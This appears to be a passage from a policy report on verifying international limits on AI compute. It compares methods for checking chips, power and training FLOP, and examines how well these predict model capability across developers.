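Each method can check some metrics better than others. For example, an inspector can count the chips in a hall but not the operations they performed last month, and a satellite can photograph a building's cooling plant but not its memory. The table rates how well each method can check each metric, and each rating is followed by the main source of error. "Good" means that a checker could measure the quantity to within a few percent, "partial" means that the estimate would be rough or have a known gap, and "weak" means that the checker could only set an upper limit or would have to guess the hardware. Inspection includes visits to chip plants and any meters that inspectors install. The last column assumes that both states trust the counters, which neither has reason to do yet.

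| | Satellites | Grid records | Trade data | Inspection | On-chip counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Weak: chip type is a guess | Weak: chip type is a guess | Partial: misses smuggled and domestic chips | Good: misses undeclared sites | Good: misses chips that don't report |
| Die area | Weak: depends on the chip count | Weak: depends on the chip count | Weak: dies share a code with ordinary processors | Good: plants can misreport yield | Good: needs a teardown of each chip type |
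| Memory | Weak: depends on the chip count | Weak: depends on the chip count | Partial: misses domestic memory | Good: versions of a chip differ | Good: misses memory not yet in a chip |
| Power | Partial: shows capacity, not use | Partial: misses on-site generation | Weak: imported chips are a rough guide | Good: misses a hidden second supply | Partial: misses cooling |
| Training FLOP | Weak: ceiling only | Weak: ceiling only | Weak: ceiling only | Weak: doesn't show what chips computed | Good: repeated work inflates the total |

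These verdicts apply to sites and shipments that a checker knows about. Every method in the table can miss an undeclared data center, although satellites have a good chance of finding one that draws more than about 10 MW if nobody has disguised it.

### Three rankings

No published study ranks the five metrics, so the rankings below are judgments based on the size of the error, the access a checker needs, how hard the figures are to falsify, the delay, and the chance of catching undeclared amounts. "Trusted hardware" means inspections plus chips with counters that both states accept.

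| Rank | No access | With inspections | With trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power | Chips | Chips |
| 2 | Chips | Die area | Die area |
| 3 | Memory | Power | Memory |
| 4 | Die area | Memory | Training FLOP |
| 5 | Training FLOP | Training FLOP | Power |

The no-access ranking assumes an American checker looking at China. Power comes first because cooling equipment is usually outdoors, and estimates for large known sites are mostly within a factor of 1.4. Chip counts are less certain, since estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Memory ranks above die area because the United States could ask SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron about their sales of high-bandwidth memory, whereas SMIC's yields are secret. A Chinese checker might rank chips equal with power, because Taiwan's export records cover most American accelerators.

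With inspections, chips move to first place. Inspectors can count them almost exactly and compare the count with production totals from chip plants to see whether any are missing. Die area rises to second because one dismantled sample gives the area for every chip of that type. Power falls to third because there is no production total to show that some of it is missing, even though meters measure it far better than satellites do. Memory falls to fourth because versions of the same chip carry different amounts and plants can switch ordinary memory lines to high-bandwidth memory.

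With trusted hardware, training FLOP would no longer rank last, because counters would record the operations directly. It would still rank below the three hardware metrics because developers could dispute which operations belong to which model. Memory would move above power because each chip could report which version it is. That would leave power last, although it would be no harder to measure than before.

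Published work supports parts of these rankings. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of the approaches they study, which fits training FLOP's rise in the rankings. No published work supports the positions of die area and memory. The third ranking is the least certain because nobody has built the counters.

### Tracking chips or tracking data centers

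Scher and Thiergart would also make chips the main thing a treaty tracks, partly because a state could split a large training run among data centers too small to find.

They also argue that a treaty about data centers would cover too much. A rule requiring states to declare every site above 5 MW would apply to hundreds or thousands of buildings, most without AI chips and some running classified government networks. Inspectors would still have to look for the chips inside. But new chips come from fewer than 20 plants, so monitors could track them from the time they are made.

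Existing chips are harder to check because millions of accelerators are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that chip tracking can keep working as treaty limits fall. But their argument relies on a supply chain dominated by TSMC and a few other companies, and they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If American inspectors couldn't enter Huawei's and SMIC's plants, new Ascend chips would go untracked, and the United States would have to go back to looking for the buildings that house them.

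Scher and Thiergart accept that searching for data centers might be enough if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but they recommend monitoring both.

### Checking one declaration in three ways

Weak methods become more useful when a checker compares their results. Suppose a state declares a site with 100,000 H100s, 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2. The site should never draw more than 120 MW, so in 90 days (2,160 hours) it should use at most 259 gigawatt-hours.

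| Check | Declared | Result | Typical error | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment in satellite images | 100 MW of IT power | 125 MW | A factor of 1.4 | Yes |
| Energy through the substation meter | At most 259 GWh | 281 GWh | About 1% | No |
| Chips in the declared halls | 100,000 | 100,000 | Under 1% | Yes |

The cooling estimate is 25% above the declaration, but errors of that size are common. The chip count matches the declaration, but it covers only the declared halls. Metered power averages 130 MW, which is 10 MW above the declared maximum and far outside the meter's error. At a PUE of 1.2, the extra power could run about 8,300 H100s in an undeclared room. The cause could also be innocent, since a site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 would draw 130 MW.

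The mismatch is enough to trigger an inspection but not to prove a violation. Inspectors would read the meters in the halls, measure the cooling plant's power use, and follow any cable that leads elsewhere. Harack and colleagues point out that declarations make violations much easier to discover, because inspectors only need to find a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusing an inspection as a violation, and that other states could presume the refusal concealed a more serious one.

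### When errors are not independent

If checks fail independently, the chance that a violation escapes all of them is the product of its chances of escaping each one:

P(undetected) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Harack and colleagues give the example of two mechanisms that a violator could evade 20% and 5% of the time, which together would miss only 1% of violations. For the site above, suppose hidden hardware had an 80% chance of escaping the cooling check, a 20% chance of escaping the meter and a 30% chance of escaping the chip count. All three would miss it 4.8% of the time.

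This is too optimistic if one cause can defeat several checks at once. Hardware at a secret site with its own generators wouldn't show up in the declared site's cooling, meter readings or chip count. If there were a 10% chance that the state had put the hardware in such a place, the chance of missing it would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.048, or about 14%. Similarly, a wrong guess about chip type distorts every conversion from power to chips, whether the power figure comes from a satellite or a meter. One security service might also control both the utility's records and the staff inspectors interview.

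Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that they describe as largely independent: on-chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a supplement. Whistleblower programs and interviews probably share a weakness, since both can fail if everyone who knows about a violation is loyal to the state. A power meter and a chip plant's production records share fewer weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence.

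More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly flagged 2% of honest sites, about 6% would get at least one flag. Monthly checks of the 106 operational Chinese sites on Strider's list would then produce about 75 false alarms a year, four times as many as the inspections New START allowed. Requiring two flags before an inspection would cut this to one or two a year, but it would lower the probability of detecting hidden hardware from 95% to 64%, given the chances assumed above for the declared site.

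### How much error a treaty can tolerate

The IAEA bases its tolerance for error on a fixed amount of nuclear material. A "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) describes the agency's core purpose as detecting the diversion of significant quantities in time. Because the amount doesn't change with the size of the plant, the tolerable percentage error is smaller at a larger plant. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1% equals one significant quantity.

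The equivalent for compute could be the number of chips that would complete a prohibited training run before anyone detected it:

chips = training limit / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds before detection)

The table assumes H100s at 40% utilization, detection after one year, and a world stock equal to 20 million H100s.

| Proposal | Training limit | H100s needed | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
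| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 0.0004% |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | 0.004% |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 0.4% |

A 5% error in the world stock would be a million chips, about 13 times the largest number in the table, 79,000. The task is easier for a smaller national stock. ChinaTalk's median estimates for China add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and 79,000 is about 4% of that. Faster detection also helps, because a violator with only 36 days would need ten times as many chips. But unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, which stays about the same, the significant number of chips would shrink as algorithms improved.

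Treaties between rival states have often used a more flexible standard called effective verification. Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that it meant being able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Panda notes that AI researchers often mix the model of IAEA safeguards, which check that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian, with that of arms control verification, in which states check each other's compliance with agreed limits.

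What counts as significant depends on the treaty's purpose. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a state should be if a perfect system covered only 80% of the other side's hardware. Suppose each side has a million H100s, so 200,000 of the other side's chips are not covered. That uncertainty might be bearable if the treaty aims to keep stocks roughly equal. It might not be if the treaty limits training runs, because those chips could perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, more than any of the four proposals would allow in one run.

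Scher and Thiergart aim for verification and enforcement that make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited run take over 100 times as long. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes 29 days on 10,000 H100s. To stretch this to eight years, a treaty would have to limit the violator to about 100 hidden H100s. They add that less effective measures could still be useful in combination.

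### Disagreements about what is achievable

Harack and colleagues find that states could verify many AI agreements, even under pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can split training among small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover it. They rate rules on data center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

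This rating is an expert judgment, since nobody has tested a complete system. It is also not fully independent of the other studies, because Aaron Scher co-wrote both this study and the one with Thiergart, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both this study and the one with Mauricio Baker.

In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote an AI risk assessment for the US government, told Shapira that current technology can't confidently verify that China has stopped AI development. This fits Harack and colleagues' rating for today, but Harris expects talks to follow a sudden disaster, which might happen before the five years of preparation are complete. If it did, governments would have to rely mainly on inspections, which Scher and Thiergart consider technically feasible now. At declared sites, a complete halt would be easier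 to check than a training limit, because inspectors could cut the power and use meters to confirm that it stayed off.

Better technology may also create new objections. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, argues that verification problems make one another worse. Closer monitoring exposes more secrets, so states try to restrict it. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more assurance. Even a series of simple compute totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI.

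Relying on training FLOP has a disadvantage, because the counters that make it verifiable also reveal more about a laboratory's work than a chip count does. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what it has disclosed. He considers it still conjecture whether such systems can work against a rival state. Harack and colleagues describe a partial solution called cryptographic escrow, in which a state commits to its data in a form it can't later change, then reveals parts of it over time or when challenged. The delay protects secrets, but a lie could also go unnoticed for longer.

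Panda and James McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Governments find it hard to dismiss the worst case when the stakes are high, and fear of a Soviet first strike shaped American planning throughout the Cold War. A treaty that had to rule out every hidden group of 16 H100s would probably be impossible to verify, but rejecting it for that reason could leave both sides knowing even less about each other. The 1963 talks on a full nuclear test ban failed. Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and Washington had asked for seven, though they disagreed about other things too.

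## How well training FLOP predicts capability

A limit on training FLOP restrains AI development only if models trained with more FLOP are more capable. This is usually true among models built the same way. Training FLOP predicts capability much less well across models from different developers or different years, and new training methods have weakened the relationship further since late 2024.

### From operations to loss

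Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses all its parameters (another name for its weights) on every token. Its training FLOP is roughly:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass takes about four. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these models the calculation should count only the parameters used.

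During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, and its loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Loss falls along a predictable curve, called a scaling law, as models and datasets grow. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, cite a common form:

loss = F + a / N^θ + b / D^φ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *F* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. If θ were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term, and another tenfold increase would halve it again. Each increase would add ten times as many parameters as the last but remove less loss.

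Useful abilities are harder to predict than loss. If a task takes 20 steps and all must be right, a model that is 90% accurate on each step completes the task 12% of the time, while one that is 99% accurate completes it 82% of the time. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole task. Scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer, which its loss doesn't measure. Heim and Koessler write in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that larger models have done worse on some tasks, though on a few of these the trend reversed as models grew further.

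### What benchmark studies find

Mertens and colleagues compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted this equation, with scores corrected for guessing:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training FLOP) + period effect + developer effect + residual

By this estimate, a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score from 50% to 69%. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, the coefficient was only 0.47, so the same increase would raise the score to 61%.

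Training compute explained 32% of the variation among all the models. Release period and developer explained about another 21%, and 47% remained unexplained. Part of the unexplained variation comes from the data. Most of the models are fine-tuned versions of 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues usually gave each version its base model's token count. Versions with very different scores can therefore have the same estimated FLOP.

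Even among the ten main developers, after allowing for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th. At that ratio, a training run of 10²⁴ operations, which Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow, could match the capability of one of 4 × 10²⁵, which they would ban. On a mathematics test, the ratio between the same percentiles was 186.

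Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found a similar trend on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On hard mathematics problems, it rose about 17 points per tenfold increase, but with much more scatter.

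A single benchmark covers a limited range of ability, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. On that scale, capability appears to rise linearly with the logarithm of training FLOP. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

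Each of three families of Meta's Llama models was built with one training recipe, so comparing models within a family helps separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Ten times more compute raised capability by about 0.39 units on average, as much as the best models gained in about eight months. But this estimate comes from only 12 models, and the gain was about 1.7 times as large in one family as in another.

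### Comparing models from the same year

Developers used more compute each year and improved their methods at the same time. A study that pools several years may therefore attribute to compute some progress that came from better methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Mertens and colleagues reduce this problem by controlling for release period, using three periods of nine to twelve months each. This makes their result the closest to a same-year comparison. Nobody appears to have published a correlation between training FLOP and ECI for models released in a single year.

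Even within a period, their sample includes both very small and very large models. Across the whole sample, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much training compute as those at the 5th. Leading models differ much less in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

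In the regression, tripling the compute of a model that scores 50% would raise its score to 59%. Using the same compute 41 times as efficiently would raise the score to 78%. Differences in method could therefore easily outweigh differences in FLOP among leading models from the same year, although the efficiency gap between flagship models is probably smaller than 41-fold.

### Most FLOP figures are outside estimates

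Companies often don't disclose the training FLOP of closed models, whose weights they keep private. Epoch AI researchers, answering questions about *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, said that FLOP data were much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The closed frontier models of 2026 lack public FLOP estimates, so nobody outside the companies can say how well FLOP predicts the capabilities that now matter most.

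GPT-4.5 shows how uncertain an outside estimate of training compute can be. Mertens and colleagues used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on estimates from the website Life Architect AI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that would be between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 H100s running at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic for 165 days could perform only 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

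The higher figure is therefore probably wrong. GPT-4.5 was the top-scoring model in the study's last period, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 88% of its score to compute. An overestimate of its FLOP would inflate that share. But when they repeated their analysis without the website's estimates, they still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier.

### How fast algorithms improve

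Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year. Scher and Thiergart cite a figure of three times a year from a 2024 study, also led by Anson Ho. Later estimates are mostly higher.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects many estimates of algorithmic progress and ends with its author's guess of 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The highest estimate here comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

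| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study led by Ho | 3 times | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 times | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times, or 20 with another method | Models at the frontier of capability |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | One author's guess for all training |
| MIRI | 16 or 60 times | Matching a capability that already exists, 2023–2025 |

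The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI looked at catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers can match a capability with less compute. Unlike the first developer, they know the capability is achievable, may know roughly how to achieve it, and can train on the output of the first model to have it. MIRI's figures also include gains from post-training, while the 2024 study covered only pretraining.

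The data are also thin. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through them. The estimated yearly reduction in compute ranged from a factor of 2 at one level to about 30,000 at another, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of roughly 60.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The commenter withdrew that objection because, without those models, the average fell to 44× but the median was still 16×. They still considered the method unreliable and expected it to overstate progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and let them compute for longer before answering. But they agreed that 3× a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

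Some of the measured progress may come from growth in compute itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain in efficiency to the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's efficiency advantage grows with scale, from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's summary. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying this result to frontier models means extrapolating a long way.

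If it holds, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also slow efficiency gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* supports the same conclusion, reporting that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

### What a fixed limit allows two years later

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP and leaves that number unchanged. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a lawful run after *t* years would match a run at signing of:

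equivalent FLOP = 10²⁵ × gᵗ

If training efficiency triples each year, a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP two years after signing would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing. To keep the same limit on capability, governments would have to lower the FLOP limit to 1.1 × 10²⁴ by then.

| Yearly gain | Equivalent of a 10²⁵ run after two years | Limit needed to offset the gain |
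|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

The last two rows apply only to capabilities that some model already has. Distillation can help a small model match a larger one, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't by itself give developers new capabilities at the same training compute. If everyone obeyed a treaty limit, the only models above it that developers could learn from would be those trained before the treaty took effect.

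### GPT-5 and the growth of post-training

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, though the exact amounts are uncertain. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

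GPT-5 was nevertheless the better model. Ho and colleagues score it at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. At the average slope of the Llama families, OpenAI would have needed 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to close that gap through scale alone. The slopes of the individual families give multiples from 16 to about 110. A treaty limit set between the two models' training FLOP would have allowed GPT-5 while banning the less capable GPT-4.5.

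Epoch AI attributes the difference to post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then began training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. They often train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods can reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

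The saving applies only to the final run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total research compute costs at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A limit on single runs wouldn't restrict that growth.

Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary because post-training compute was growing quickly. By one estimate, developers could increase it tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute and pretraining compute stayed constant, the two would be equal in eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders can't check this without better data.

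This growth also affects what a treaty should count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Counting only pretraining would now leave out a potentially large part of training compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this by setting a separate limit for post-training.

### Inference, distillation and data

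A finished model can also do better by using more compute for each answer. Suppose it solves a programming problem in 10% of attempts, and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, it would succeed 88% of the time. The extra attempts don't change its training FLOP, so a training limit applies equally whether the model gets one attempt or 20. Ansari cites work that treats extra inference as a loophole in compute thresholds.

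Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no data on this extra compute. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor.

Distillation also weakens the link between training FLOP and capability, by greatly reducing the student model's own training FLOP. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. For models trained on synthetic data from other models, a treaty would have to specify how much of the other models' compute to count.

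Better data can also replace compute. Companies have moved from largely unfiltered web text to carefully selected and synthetic data, and Epoch AI's author suspects that this accounts for most of the measured efficiency gains. It may also help explain why Mertens and colleagues found Microsoft's models about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, since Microsoft's Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic data.

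### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best available way to choose which models deserve closer scrutiny, though they accept that it is a crude measure of risk. Developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Developers who keep the same methods can't cut compute without making the model worse. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $70 million, assuming a low rental price.

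Heim and Koessler argue that compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk. Each step adds error. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. That may be enough to choose which models to examine, but it is weak grounds for banning one. Heim and Koessler would therefore use evaluations of a model to decide most of the safety measures it needs. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way, requiring evaluations and risk assessments for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

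The treaty proposals go further and would ban all training above a fixed limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) opposes using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Al Ramiah and colleagues defend such a limit in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, arguing that evaluations can't cover every risk an advanced system might pose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues more modestly that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate AI systems well.

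In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that compute works even as a filter. She argues that its relationship to risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities emerge at each scale. If she is right, dangerous models could fall below the threshold and escape scrutiny. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers another reason to find ways to use less compute.

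Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for, and expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual. The spread of reasoning models supports Hooker on the speed of change, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 within about a year of the new methods appearing. But evidence from Mertens and colleagues suggests that the first model to reach a new level of capability usually needs a lot of compute, while later models often don't. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score of 15% fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. A FLOP threshold is therefore more likely to catch the first model with a dangerous capability than later models with the same capability.

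Lowering the threshold over time would catch more of those copies. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise it quickly, as the European Commission can without a vote of the full Parliament. Under a treaty between the United States and China, both governments would have to agree to each change, or to a schedule at the start. Agreeing on a schedule would be difficult while estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely. After two years, offsetting a 16-fold annual gain would require a limit 28 times lower than offsetting a threefold annual gain would.

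## How well hardware stocks and power predict capability

Chips and power are easier to check than training FLOP, but they are less directly related to what a model can do. A developer's hardware limits how much compute it can use for training, but the developer with the most hardware may not have the best model. A treaty that caps chips relies on that limit, while an intelligence agency that counts a rival's chips to judge its models assumes that hardware stocks predict capability well.

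### How much the ceiling restricts

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and attributes this mainly to larger AI supercomputers.

OpenAI's history fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 126 to 143 to 155 over the same period. But its methods also changed. Epoch AI finds that the record ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

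The ceiling that hardware stocks place on training compute is now too high to separate the leading developers. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had the least compute of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. In 90 days at 40% utilization, that hardware could perform 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly twice the highest training limit in the four treaty proposals.

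Developers don't always train on all the chips they have. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used only 32,000, and Meta never released the resulting model, Llama 4 Behemoth.

If the world's stock of chips were frozen, a single developer could still gain compute by taking over chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. Had the stock been frozen then, OpenAI could in principle still have increased its compute about sevenfold.

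### Compute and scores at five developers

The table compares the five developers' compute in December 2025 with their best ECI scores by early August 2026. The gap of about seven months allows some time for training and release. Brackets give 90% intervals.

| Developer | Compute used, million H100-equivalents | Power | Best model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 1.9 GW | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
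| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 1.4 GW | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | – | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 (152.1–156.6) |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 0.6 GW | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 (152.4–155.9) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Where *d* is the difference between a developer's two ranks and *n* is the number of developers:

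ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 36 / 120 = 0.7

This looks like a fairly strong relationship, but a random ordering of the five companies would agree at least this well 12% of the time. The ranks are also uncertain, because Google, Meta and xAI are within a point of each other, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. Changing the order within those two groups can put the correlation anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, before allowing for errors in the compute estimates.

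The sample also leaves out developers with less compute. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.3, above the best models from Google, Meta and xAI. If Moonshot had less compute than xAI, which seems likely, adding it would lower the correlation to 0.43.

Power figures are available for only three of the five companies, too few for a useful correlation. Anthropic's figure comes from a memo by its competitor OpenAI, and xAI's covers only its two Colossus sites. Epoch AI also calculated OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute mainly from their power, so the compute and power columns aren't independent tests.

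Hardware stocks also change too slowly to predict which model is best, because the lead changes often. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, but Epoch AI finds that the next-longest lead lasted just over three months.

### Colossus 2 and the Grok models

Which AI data center is largest depends on whether size is measured by power or compute. In September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 was the largest in operation. By late November, Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken it in IT power, with 1,037 MW to Colossus 2's 946 MW, but Epoch AI still ranked Colossus 2 first in compute, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents to New Carlisle's 818,000.

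xAI's models didn't have a matching lead. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, scored 8.6 ECI points below Claude Fable 5. OpenAI had passed Grok 4.5's score seven months earlier. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and did much better. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, gave it 61, five points more than Grok 4.5. That put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. An analyst using Colossus 2 to predict xAI's position would have been badly wrong in July and nearly right a month later.

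Timing may be part of the explanation. Colossus 2 had only its first 110,000 GPUs until at least January 2026, and a second group of the same size was running by April. xAI may have done much of Grok 4.5's training before the site reached its later size.

xAI's Colossus 1 is an earlier test of whether hardware stocks predict capability. Epoch AI lists it as the largest site by compute from September 2024 to June 2025, but OpenAI and Google set every record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) during that time. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, came within a point of the record.

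By mid-2026, xAI was also renting out some of its hardware. Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites had 1.4 million H100-equivalents, of which xAI kept about 1.1 million. Google agreed to rent about 280,000 more from October. Someone who credited the whole stock to xAI would have overestimated its compute by about a quarter in mid-2026 and missed that Anthropic, a stronger competitor, was using the rest.

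### What developers use their chips for

Chip rental greatly affects the company comparison. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, Meta 2.3 million and SpaceX about 550,000, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very few. Ranking the same five developers by the chips they or their parent companies own, with OpenAI and Anthropic tied for last, changes the correlation with ECI to −0.56. An inspector with an accurate chip count can therefore still misjudge which company has the most capable models, unless the inspector also has the rental contracts.

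Owners also divide their chips among several businesses. Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind used between a third and two-thirds of Google's compute in 2025. Analysts estimated that Meta used 50% to 60% of its GPUs to choose which ads and posts to show users.

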